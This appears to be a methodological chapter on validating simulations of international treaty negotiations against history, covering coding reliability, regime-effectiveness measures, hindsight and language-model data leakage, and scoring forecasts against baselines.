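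Codebooks reduce disagreement without removing it. The states that wanted a strong regime held the advantage in power in 70 percent of cases in the larger database, but in only 42 percent in the smaller one. Some of that gap remained when Breitmeier and colleagues compared only the regimes that appear in both. These states' power was associated with success in the smaller database but, in the first analysis, with failure in the larger one. Breitmeier and colleagues did not think the difference in coding alone could explain this reversal. Still, an analyst who tested a model of power politics on only one of the databases could have been misled.

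Researchers report how much two coders agree, but the simple percentage can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two coders classify the same 100 treaty provisions, each calls 90 of them binding, and they agree on 84. Two people who each labelled 90 percent of the provisions "binding" at random would agree on 82 percent of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. For scales from 0 to 100, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also treats a disagreement of 50 points as worse than one of 5.

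The analyst should finish the codebook before the first run of a back-test. It should specify which documents count as the record, when coders read them, how to treat ambiguous passages, how to combine two coders' scores, and how large an error still counts as a match. The coders should not know what the simulation predicted. If the simulation produces a draft treaty, as it may with language-model agents, they can score the simulated and real texts side by side without being told which is which, at least where the real one is obscure enough that they won't recognize it.

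### Predictions too vague to fail

The codebook has to cover the simulation's predictions as well as the historical record. Suppose a simulation of the Paris talks predicts an agreement of "moderate ambition". The 13 scores that Sprinz and colleagues gave the real agreement average 44, which sounds moderate. But an analyst could also defend a prediction of high ambition by citing the goal for 2100, which scored 80, or one of low ambition by citing the goal for 2050, which scored 10, even though both scores rest on the same paragraph of the agreement.

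Scenario labels cause the same trouble, as with Schwab's archetypes and the GDPR. Hickmann, Bertram and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Global Climate Policy Futures and Their Representation in Integrated Assessment Models*, describe four futures for climate governance: a return to binding targets set from above, national pledges with a "strong joint commitment", national pledges with a weak one, and a breakdown of cooperation. In the weak version, governments coordinate loosely and fail to strengthen their pledges. In the breakdown, countries steadily withdraw from agreements. When the United States left the Paris Agreement and nearly everyone else stayed, it was unclear whether that counted as weak commitment or the start of a breakdown. Hickmann and colleagues didn't need to settle such questions because they wanted broad types for sorting existing climate models, but anyone who scores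 a simulation by these labels does. A codebook might define a breakdown as the departure of parties that together produce a third of the world's emissions.

Defining a word like "moderate" as a numerical range helps only if the range is narrow. A range of 25 to 75 covers half of a 100-point scale, so a simulation that picked a 50-point range at random would often be right.

### Estimating what a regime changed

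To score a prediction about impact, the analyst has to compare the world with one in which the regime never existed. The best-known way of putting that comparison into a number is the Oslo–Potsdam solution, named after the cities where its designers worked. It measures a regime's effectiveness, E, as

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

AP is actual performance, the state of the problem with the regime in place. NR is the no-regime counterfactual, an estimate of what the problem would have been without it. CO is the collective optimum, the best result the parties could have achieved together. The numerator is the improvement the regime produced, and the denominator is the improvement that was possible. A regime that changed nothing scores 0, and one that achieved everything possible scores 1.

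As an invented example, suppose actual warming under a climate regime is 2.8 °C, the optimum is 1.5 °C, and warming without the regime would have been 3.6 °C. Then E = (2.8 − 3.6) / (1.5 − 3.6) = 0.38, so the regime achieved a little over a third of the possible reduction in warming. If warming without the regime would have been 3.0 °C, the same actual warming gives E = (2.8 − 3.0) / (1.5 − 3.0) = 0.13. If it would have been 2.6 °C, E is negative, which means the regime increased warming.

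Nobody can observe what would have happened without a regime, so any historical figure for its effect comes from a model. If an analyst reports that her simulation correctly predicted an effectiveness of about 0.4, she has shown only that it matches whichever model produced the 3.6 °C figure.

That other model may even closely resemble hers. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, list five ways to estimate the counterfactual: panels of experts, simulation, political cost-benefit analysis, the situation before the regime, and statistical models that separate the regime's effect from other causes. For the simulation, they suggest starting a model of political decisions at the beginning of the period and running it without the regime. If the analyst did this with her own model, and then tested the model against the resulting value of E, she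 would partly be comparing it with itself. The situation before the regime is the easiest estimate to obtain, but it ignores everything that would have changed without the regime.

Case studies and statistical studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same regime. Young's *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* describes the European agreements on cross-border air pollution as slow to start but increasingly effective, and case studies support this view. Yet Mitchell and colleagues report that most statistical studies of those agreements found little effect on emissions. They suggest that statistical studies look for an average effect across all members, while case studies look for an effect on particular states, so both could be right. The analyst should choose which estimates to use before running the simulation, since otherwise she could pick the study that agrees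 with her results.

### The dispute over the measure

Oran Young, a leading scholar of regimes, criticized the Oslo–Potsdam solution in *Inferences and Indices* (2001), mainly over two terms that cannot be observed, the counterfactual and the optimum. One version of the measure defines the counterfactual as a Nash equilibrium, in which no state could do better by changing its own policy alone. Young objected that some games have several such equilibria, so the counterfactual may not be a single number. He also thought the definition assumes no cooperation without the regime, which would exaggerate what the regime achieved, and leaves out forces such as population growth and new technology. He considered the optimum just as contestable because people disagree about what is best. A regime could also score well even if its side effects outweighed its benefits.

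Hovi and colleagues accepted that there can be several equilibria. They rejected the charge that they had assumed no cooperation, partly because the experts who supplied the actual estimates knew how far states had been cooperating before the regime began. They answered the criticism about missing forces by saying that every theory in political science leaves something out, and that Young had offered nothing better.

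Their most useful argument for a back-test is that a measure can be wrong about levels and still right about the direction of change. The invented figures illustrate this. If stricter rules reduce warming from 2.8 °C to 2.5 °C, E rises from 0.38 to 0.52 with the higher counterfactual and from 0.13 to 0.33 with the lower one. A simulation that predicted an improvement would be right either way. The argument is weaker for comparisons between regimes, because it requires the errors to be about the same size, and there is no reason to expect similar errors in an estimate of warming without Paris and an estimate of the number of nuclear powers without the NPT.

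In *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, Young (2003) found the Oslo-Potsdam measure attractive as a concept but held that it had solved neither the problem of the counterfactual nor that of the optimum. He also rejected the idea that a faulty measure is better than none. In *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) answered that their measure was imperfect rather than fundamentally flawed. They added that most of the alternatives can show whether a regime made a difference but not whether it solved the problem.

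Young seems to have the better argument against using a single value of E as the correct answer in a test. But the formula forces an analyst to state her counterfactual and her optimum, which she could otherwise leave vague. The score also depends on which optimum she chooses. The Paris Agreement mentions both 1.5 °C and 2 °C, and using 2 °C in the first calculation raises the score from 0.38 to 0.50. A reasonable compromise is to calculate E for every defensible pair of counterfactual and optimum, and to count a simulation as wrong only if its prediction falls outside the resulting range. For many regimes that range will be so wide that hardly any simulation could fail, so the analyst would do better to test outputs instead.

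### Choosing when to read the result

Even a simple output can change over time. A simulation that predicted American membership of the Paris Agreement would have been right in 2017, wrong in December 2020 and right in 2022, and would be wrong today.

Impacts and outcomes vary even more. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships. Five years later they were keeping to the limits, but twenty years later Japan had left the treaty and was at war with the United States and Britain. Young gives the regime for North Pacific fur seals as another example of success followed by collapse. The European air pollution convention, by contrast, grew stronger over time. Governments signed it in 1979, and after five years it still contained no limit on emissions, but the first came in 1985.

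*Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness* (Grundig, 2012) proposes measuring effectiveness over the whole time a regime operates, and also counting what is lost while governments negotiate. Suppose one regime scores 0.6 in each of ten years, while another scores 0 for five years and then 0.6 for five. Both score 0.6 in the tenth year, but their ten-year averages are 0.6 and 0.3. The difference matters for a simulation that mainly predicts delay, like the analyst's.

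She can choose several dates in advance for measuring outcomes, perhaps five, ten and twenty years after adoption, and report the result for each. One date should match the period her AI forecast covers. If the forecast runs only to 2030, the NPT's state in 1975 is a fairer test than its state now.

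## Limiting the simulation to what was known at the time

An information cut-off is the date of the latest information that a simulation's inputs may contain. If the analyst starts her simulation of the NPT on 1 January 1965, her players may know that China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, but not that the United States would propose a draft treaty in August 1965. Leakage is knowledge from after the cut-off that reaches the simulation. It can come from documents written later, from designers who know the outcome, or from a language model trained on accounts of it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through a model's inputs from leakage through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Carefully dating the inputs can remove leakage from them, but not from the weights.

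### Judging the past with the ending in mind

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The war had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented an outcome as the true one, a different outcome for each group, so three of the four read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

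Reporting an outcome raised the average probability readers gave it in all 24 comparisons, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. In one group of students, those who were given no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34 percent, while those who had read that it happened put it at 57 percent. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. On a scale of relevance from 1 to 7, students rated the passage's remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.8 if they believed the British had won, but 4.3 if they had no ending. This effect may be more harmful than the first for someone building a model, because it influences which variables she includes.

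Telling students to disregard the ending hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who did not know it, which was not significantly less than the original difference of 10.8 points. Students asked to guess the answers of others who had not been told the ending guessed 8.7 points too high.

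Replications of the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who had first judged knowing the outcome lowered their estimate of its probability from 59 to 49 percent when asked to judge as if they didn't know it, an adjustment about as large as the usual bias. People can sometimes correct for what they know, but an analyst who has always known that the NPT exists has no earlier judgement of her own to check the correction against.

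### Building the inputs from the dated record

The usual precaution is to give the model a file on each actor in which every item has a source and a date. Le and colleagues build such files for their policy benchmark. Each file describes the actor's institutional role, past positions and actions, resources and relationships as the public record stood before the decision, and leaves out the policy's consequences. The researchers acknowledge that this does not restrict what was in the model's training data.

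The relevant date for a document is when it was written, not when it was published. The simulation can include a secret 1964 memorandum that the US government released in the 1990s, but only in the files of actors who could have seen it in 1964. Its selection may still introduce some hindsight, because the editors who chose it for release knew which arguments had turned out to matter.

Search engines have a similar fault. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with the results limited to dates before December 2018. The city's Institute of Virology came up prominently, although it became world-famous only with covid-19. Some pages also had the wrong date. One dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize that the committee did not announce until October. Searching a fixed collection of newspapers and official records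 by plain word matching is safer but will miss more relevant material.

Statistics need the same care because their publishers revise them. In 2002 Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer hold the original figures. In 2015 China raised its official figures for coal use in earlier years by up to 17 percent, so a simulation of the Paris talks that starts before the revision should use the lower figures. Economists studying the United States can consult an archive that preserves each data series as it stood on a given date. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used this archive to test whether language models that read central-bank documents benefit from remembering what happened next. For most treaties, an analyst would have to find the original figures in the yearbooks of the time.

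Knowledge of the outcome probably enters a simulation most easily through the estimates of each party's preferences. In 1964 a major obstacle to a treaty was an American proposal for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several allies, including West Germany. The Soviet Union rejected any treaty that would permit it. Positions can be placed on a scale from 0, where the treaty forbids allies to share nuclear weapons in any way, to 100, where it permits the fleet. In an example with invented numbers, Washington is at 80 and Moscow at 0, based on statements from 1964, and a simple bargaining model predicts the average, 40. Coders place the final treaty at 20, so the model is wrong by 20 points.

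The analyst then reads a memoir from the 1980s in which a retired official recalls that Washington was never very serious about the fleet. She moves the American position to 40, and the model predicts 20, which matches the actual outcome exactly. She could also get 20 by leaving the position at 80 and giving Washington a third of Moscow's weight, since (80 × 1/3 + 0 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 20. Either way, the model's prediction that the fleet would be dropped relies on the recollections of someone who already knew that it had been.

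The official may be right. In December 1964 President Johnson told American negotiators not to press the allies to accept the fleet, and an analyst who lowers Washington's number because of that instruction is using evidence from before the cut-off. But statements from the time can also mislead. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) points out that governments misrepresent their preferences on purpose. She would do better to run the model over the whole range that evidence from before the cut-off allows. If that range is 50 to 80 for Washington, the predictions run from 25 to 40, and she should report that none is as low as 20.

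Ideally, the people who set the model's parameters, like those who rate the cases, have not seen the outcome. Where that is impossible, as with the NPT, modelers can set the parameters using other cases or use estimates that experts made before the event, such as those used in the forecasts that Sprinz and colleagues published before the Paris conference. Even a list of categories can reflect hindsight. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried a simple word list for reading the Federal Reserve's statements, but did not treat it as free of hindsight because its phrases reflected language that the Fed adopted later.

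A question can give away its own answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster asked in 2025, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question already has an answer can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10 percent in another, had this kind of flaw. Similarly, a player asked on 1 January 1965 whether governments will open a treaty for signature by July 1968 may suspect that the month was chosen because a treaty opened for signature then.

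### Telling a language model to forget

A current language model's training data describes all three regimes many times over. The easiest countermeasure is to tell the model that the year is 1965 and that it knows nothing of later events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested instructions like these on nine models with 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions had resolved before any model's training data ended, and the others resolved after all the models' data ended. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, so models that ignored later events should have done equally well on both.

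The models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 percent of the gap. It closed only 33 percent in politics and geopolitics, compared with 91 percent in business, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much more coverage. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, a model given this instruction put the probability at 100 percent and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified.

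Most leaks are harder to spot. Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 compared with 0.067 in Brier score (the squared difference between a stated probability and the result, coded 1 or 0). Yet 98.8 percent of their written explanations did not refer to later events. A lack of anachronisms in the transcript of a simulated negotiation is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use its knowledge of the outcome.

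*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) helps to explain why the instruction fails. Three models changed their answers as instructed 82.5 percent of the time when a question was directly about a fact from after the cut-off, but only 19.2 percent of the time when it was about a consequence of such a fact. For example, a model told to use no knowledge from after 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that postponed them to 2021 had not yet happened. Governance simulations depend mostly on consequences, since the players must judge what Moscow would accept, for example, rather than whether the NPT exists.

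In that study, reasoning models did considerably better on consequences than the other models, with success rates of about 50 to 70 percent, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. The results may differ because the earlier study counted changed answers, whereas Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of probabilities. A memory can make a probability more accurate without determining the answer.

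Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cut-off and then list relevant facts from before it, each with its year. With one model, this raised the success rate on 900 historical events from 72 to 89.5 percent, but the rate on questions about consequences reached only 59 percent, up from 39. Telling another model, GPT-4o, just to think step by step lowered its success rate on such questions from about 50 to 25 percent.

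### Detecting what the model remembers

Another approach is to ask the model in a separate session to recall the outcome, and to discard the case if it can. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether American economic growth in that quarter had been above or below 2 percent. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing should give 0.5. But a model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, presumably because it had learned to associate certain kinds of dates with growth. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a model remembers the outcome. It is better to compare its score with that of a model whose training data ends before the quarters being tested. Six of seven modern models scored higher than such a model.

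Arunkumar and colleagues found that memory made their growth forecasts at most a few percent more accurate, a difference too small for their test to distinguish from chance. In other settings, even a partial memory could matter a great deal. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) considers a forecast that memory pulls a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining distance is 1 − w of the original, so the squared error falls by a fraction 1 − (1 − w)². Suppose a forecaster with no memory of the outcome gives a treaty a 0.4 probability of being signed, and governments sign it. The Brier score is 0.36. A memory that pulls the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.7, reduces the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction that knowing the outcome would give.

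Zhang and Stadie also show that a higher score on older questions does not prove leakage. They tested five leading models on questions that had all resolved after the models' training data ended, and four still did significantly better on the older ones. The likely reason is that training data is legitimately more informative about the months just before and after it ends. This weakens one of Li and colleagues' checks, in which a model with later training data beat one with earlier data on the same questions. Li and colleagues have stronger evidence that errors jump at each model's own cut-off, which resembles a method that Zhang and Stadie recommend. That method found no significant leakage at the cut-offs of five models that a simple comparison of scores on older and newer questions would have flagged, so the size of the problem for recent events is still in dispute. There is much less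 room for dispute about a treaty from 1968, because every current model's training data includes decades of writing about it.

### What the other remedies cost

Replacing names with "Country A" and "Country B" takes little work, but a language model would recognise the NPT as easily as human raters would, because the facts that players need also identify the case. Two superpowers lead rival alliances, three other states have nuclear weapons, one of them acquired its first only weeks ago, and one alliance is discussing a shared nuclear fleet. No other moment in history fits that description. Removing enough details to make the case unrecognisable would leave the players little to negotiate about.

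Hiding names also affects more than a model's recall. Arunkumar and colleagues cite work by Glasserman and Lin in which removing company names from headlines improved a model's trading results, even on news from its training period. The names had apparently distracted the model more than they had helped it remember. A change in score after names are hidden therefore doesn't measure leakage alone.

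For a famous case, altering an important fact is more informative. The analyst might run the simulation fifty times with the true record and fifty times with a version in which West Germany already has its own nuclear bomb. If the same share of runs ends in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the same five nuclear powers, the model is probably repeating history from its training data. She has to choose a fact that nearly everyone agrees was important, because otherwise an unchanged result might be correct. She also cannot score the altered runs for accuracy, since no record exists of what governments would have done.

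The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the cut-off. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained one with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a smaller one, TypewriterLM, and tested both on historical events. Talkie correctly explained and dated 34.5 percent of the events before its cut-off, and the best version of TypewriterLM 6.2 percent. Models with such large gaps in their knowledge of recent history would be poorly suited to simulating negotiators.

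Training a model only on old text is difficult partly because machine transcriptions of old print are poor. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised that to 70 percent. Later information also leaks into these models. Talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and TypewriterLM contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the TypewriterLM leak to library records that date every volume of a journal by the year the series began.

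No suitable model seems to exist for 1965. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a Polish model of this kind, lists the Ranke-4B models, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, and the ChronoGPT models, with one for each year from 1999 to 2024. The yearly *StoriesLM* models are trained on American news up to 1963, but they fill in missing words and cannot play a negotiator. The same is true of the 125 models in the later family that Sarkar describes in *StoriesLM v2 1950*. Copyright would also be an obstacle to training a model with a 1964 cut-off. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that year. For the Paris Agreement, the analyst could use the ChronoGPT version that ends in 2014, although with about 1.5 billion parameters it is tiny by current standards.

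The last option is to test a model only on events after its training data ends. This rules out all three regimes and leaves the fewest test events for the newest models. Stated cut-off dates are also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023 to describe a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November, though earlier reports may have been enough to predict the date. Leaving a margin of a few months, or using only events after the model's release, reduces the risk of testing on events in the training data. Either rule leaves plenty of parliamentary votes to predict but very few treaties, which take years to negotiate.

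For the NPT, the analyst should rely on equations or on human players given a file limited to what was known at the time. She can also run language-model agents, but should label their results as contaminated and report what happened when she altered the facts.

### An input file for 1 January 1965

The table shows how she might sort some of the material for a simulation of the NPT.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
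|---|---|---|
| UN resolution of December 1961 calling for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons | Include | Public |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and its list of signatories | Include | Public |
| China's nuclear test of 16 October 1964 | Include | Public |
| American and Soviet statements on the NATO fleet up to December 1964 | Include | Public, though possibly insincere |
| Secret American intelligence estimate of October 1964 on possible new nuclear powers | American file only | Other governments had not seen it |
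| True size of the Soviet arsenal, from archives opened later | Soviet file only | Washington had only its own estimates |
| Johnson's appointment of a committee on nuclear proliferation, November 1964 | Include | Before the cut-off |
| That committee's report of 21 January 1965 | Exclude | Three weeks too late |
| American and Soviet draft treaties of August and September 1965 | Exclude | Too late |
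| Officials' later memoirs | Exclude | Written with the ending known; diary entries from 1964 may enter |
| India's nuclear test of 1974 and North Korea's withdrawal of 2003 | Exclude | Too late |

Some leaks come from wording. The file can list the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon by the end of 1964, but it should not call them "the nuclear-weapon states", a legal category that the treaty later defined. It can report that Leonid Brezhnev became leader of the Soviet Communist Party in October 1964, but calling the new leadership stable would probably reflect the author's knowledge that he stayed for eighteen years.

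The players' task should not mention a non-proliferation treaty as the expected result. The analyst can ask them which agreements on nuclear weapons, if any, will exist at the end of 1966, 1968 and 1970, and take the options from proposals that governments had discussed in Geneva in 1964. These included a freeze on missiles and bombers, a complete test ban, a halt to the production of material for bombs, and an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The analyst can also include forecasts published by 1964 of how many states would get the bomb.

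Even a file with accurate dates will be biased if its compiler includes only the documents that now seem important. The compiler can reduce this bias with a mechanical rule, such as taking every paper that governments submitted to the Geneva disarmament conference in 1964, or a random sample of them. The players will then have to read a good deal about proposals that were never adopted, as the diplomats did.

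## Scoring the results against simple baselines

The analyst runs a simulated treaty negotiation 1,000 times. The governments sign a treaty in 620 runs and fail to in the other 380. The real negotiation took place only once, and the governments signed. She could have claimed a match with either outcome, by citing the 620 runs if the governments signed or the 380 if the talks collapsed.

### One record and a thousand runs

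A poor match is also hard to interpret, because even a correct model can produce one. Brown, Page and colleagues demonstrated this in *Path dependence and the validation of agent-based spatial models of land use* (2005), using an artificial landscape where simulated residents choose plots one after another. They treated one run of their model as the true history, then ran the same model at least 30 more times. In one version, which had two equally attractive areas, the reruns put on average only 22 percent of the development where the "history" had it. The score was low even though the model was correct, because early arrivals settled in one area or the other more or less by chance and later ones followed them. Brown and colleagues thought a score this low would probably lead reviewers to reject the model.

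They addressed this by separating the places that the model develops in at least 90 percent of runs from those it develops only sometimes. Researchers can separate the provisions in a treaty simulation the same way. If 95 percent of runs produce a treaty with international inspectors and half produce one with a withdrawal clause, a real treaty without inspectors counts heavily against the simulation, while one without a withdrawal clause hardly counts against it.

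A real outcome that lies within the range of a simulation's runs is weak evidence for the simulation, because a wide enough range contains every possible outcome. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, describes the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises wide ranges. For each point on a scale, the analyst takes the share of runs at or below that point and subtracts 1 if the real outcome was also at or below it, or 0 if it was not. The score is the sum of the squared differences along the scale. The table applies this score to the legal form of the Paris Agreement, which Sprinz and colleagues placed at 70 out of 100.

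| Runs spread evenly over | Range contains 70? | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | Yes | 1.7 |
| 0 to 100 | Yes | 12.3 |
| 40 to 60 | No | 16.7 |
| 50 in every run | No | 20.0 |

The range from 0 to 100 was certain to contain the outcome, but it scores about seven times worse than the narrow range around 70. It still scores better than the narrow range that missed the outcome, which seems fair.

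### The Brier score and the skill score

For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is the Brier score, averaged over all N cases:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is the result, coded 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Exaggeration does not pay. If the analyst believes that a treaty has a 62 percent chance, she expects a score of 0.62 × (1 − p)² + 0.38 × p², which is lowest when she states exactly 62 percent.

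Her simulation gave the treaty a 62 percent chance of being signed, and the governments signed it, so the simulation scores (0.62 − 1)² = 0.144, where lower is better. Suppose that 80 percent of comparable earlier negotiations had ended in a treaty. A forecast of 80 percent, based on that figure alone, would have scored (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04. The simulation favored the outcome that occurred but still scored worse than a forecast that used no details of the case.

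The skill score expresses this comparison as a single number:

Skill = 1 − (simulation's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative skill is worse than the baseline. Here the skill is 1 − 0.144/0.04 = −2.6.

One case cannot show which forecast was better, however. If the talks had failed, the simulation would have scored 0.384 and the base rate 0.64. On a single case, the forecast that gave the actual outcome the higher probability always scores better, so a forecaster who always says 100 percent would have beaten both. *Forecast verification* warns that a single probability is hard to verify and that skill scores are unstable in small samples.

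The comparison starts to be informative over ten cases. If eight of them end in treaties, the base rate of 80 percent scores 0.16 on average. A simulation that gives every case a 62 percent chance scores 0.192, a skill of −0.2. One that gives 90 percent to the eight successes and 50 percent to the two failures scores 0.058, a skill of 0.64. The last simulation does better because it distinguishes the cases, which a base rate can't do because it gives them all the same probability.

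Rare events make a bad simulation look good. Le and colleagues found 558 bills on AI in the US Congress since 2015, of which 14 had become law. Predicting that every bill would fail is right 97.5 percent of the time. Giving every bill the base rate of 2.5 percent as its chance of passing produces a Brier score of 0.024, where lower is better. A simulation that scored 0.03 on these bills would look very accurate but have negative skill, meaning that it did worse than the base rate.

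### Choosing a baseline that is hard to beat

Different predictions need different baselines.

| What the simulation predicts | Suitable baseline | What the baseline says |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a party will still be a member next year | No change | Whatever was true at the cut-off |
| Whether governments will adopt a proposal | Base rate | The share of comparable earlier proposals they adopted |
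| What a text will say on a disputed point | Average position | The mean of the parties' positions on the scale |
| An event with few precedents | Single expert | One specialist's probability |
| The same, with several specialists available | Expert average | The mean of their probabilities |

For a quantity that moves steadily, such as a country's emissions, a forecast of "no change" is too easy to beat, so the analyst should also use a baseline that continues the recent trend. She should calculate any base rate from the reference class she wrote down when choosing her cases, using only cases that had ended before the cut-off.

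The average of the actors' positions is a simple baseline with a good record. *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006) reports a comparison of bargaining models on 66 EU legislative proposals. The best predictions came from an average weighted by each actor's power and by how much it cared about the issue. More elaborate models of threats, exchanges and voting rules all did worse. However, *Power in the European Union* (Golub, 2020) notes that the same average makes "huge prediction errors" when the modeller equates power with formal voting weight. An analyst who picks the weights after seeing the outcome can choose ones that make this baseline predict badly, so the plain unweighted average belongs in the comparison too.

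Beating one expert is a modest achievement, since the unaided experts in Green and Armstrong's study barely beat chance. The average of several experts' forecasts is harder to beat, because its Brier score can never be worse than the average of their separate scores. If two experts say 50 and 90 percent and the event happens, they score 0.25 and 0.01, or 0.13 on average, while their average forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. Vesco, Hegre and colleagues (2022) saw a similar effect in *United they stand*, which reports on a contest to predict the escalation of armed conflicts. A simple combination of the entries did better than the average entry.

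Simulations with language-model agents also need a baseline without agents. Le and colleagues tested predictions of whether policies would help or harm the stakeholders they affect. A single request to a model given the whole policy and all the stakeholders scored 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Separate agents for each stakeholder scored 0.65, rising to 0.70 after three rounds of discussion. Testing only the agents would have shown the improvement after discussion, but not that a single request scored higher.

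Scripted agents are another simple baseline. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority would decide any unresolved issues. Without structured notes on the negotiation, agents from four families of language model reached agreement in one of 315 runs. Simple scripted agents that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs of one scenario. Neither rate closely matches the human record, since real negotiations of this type in the United States reach full consensus about a third of the time.

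How good a result looks can depend on the baseline. Le and colleagues scored predictions of whether policies would pass by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on adopted policies and the accuracy on failed ones. Their system scored 0.80 from the text of a bill alone and 0.89 when it also had a dated list of earlier events. Both scores are well above the 0.50 expected from a coin flip, but a rule that used only the jurisdiction scored 0.86, because adoption rates in their collection differ so much between jurisdictions. The system therefore did worse than the rule when it had only the text, and with earlier events it closed about a fifth of the gap between the rule and a perfect score. A version with many agents scored 0.96, but Le and colleagues regard that result as contaminated by later knowledge and report it only as an upper bound.

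### What a few cases can show

Suppose the analyst counts a hit when her simulation gives the real outcome a probability above 50 percent, and it gets three hits in three independent cases. If its true hit rate is h, the probability of three hits is h³. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on h, which is 0.05^(1/3), or about 37 percent. So three hits out of three are compatible with a simulation that misses more often than it hits. The bound rises slowly with more cases.

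| Hits without a miss | Lower bound on the true hit rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

One miss in thirty lowers the bound from 90 to 85 percent. The baseline also matters, because where governments adopt 80 percent of proposals, someone who always predicts adoption gets three in a row right about half the time.

Repeated runs do not add cases, so a million runs of the Paris talks would still be one test against one historical record. When all 15 runs of one of Andric's settings ended without agreement, he used a slightly different formula to calculate a lower bound of 80 percent on how often the simulation fails. That bound does not measure how often people would fail.

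Small samples have misled researchers in this field. A model built on threats between negotiators did at least as well as its rivals on an early, small set of EU decisions. On the 66 proposals it did much worse than the weighted average, and Schneider and colleagues attributed its earlier success to "statistical good fortune".

The safest course is to compute one score per treaty and count treaties rather than provisions, because provisions of the same treaty share causes. Sprinz and colleagues scored 13 issues in the Paris talks, but a simulation that got 12 right would not have passed 12 independent tests. An American delegation that could not get a treaty through the Senate would resist both binding targets and binding payments, so a simulation that represents this one constraint correctly gets several provisions right at once. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases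 is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of issues and r is the average correlation between the errors. With 13 issues and a correlation of 0.5, that gives 13 / (1 + 12 × 0.5), or about 1.9.

Even that score can mislead if errors cancel. The 13 Paris scores average 44, so a simulation that predicted 44 on every issue would have an average error of zero and still be wrong on almost all of them. Averaging the absolute errors avoids this. *Evaluation of integrated assessment model hindcast experiments* (Snyder, Link and Calvin, 2017) reports a related problem from comparing a model's simulated land use with the record from 1990 to 2010. Global totals alone were not enough to judge the model, which forces global supply to equal global demand. The paper recommends checking regions and sectors separately. For a treaty, that would mean publishing the error for each issue.

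### Too many settings and too many attempts

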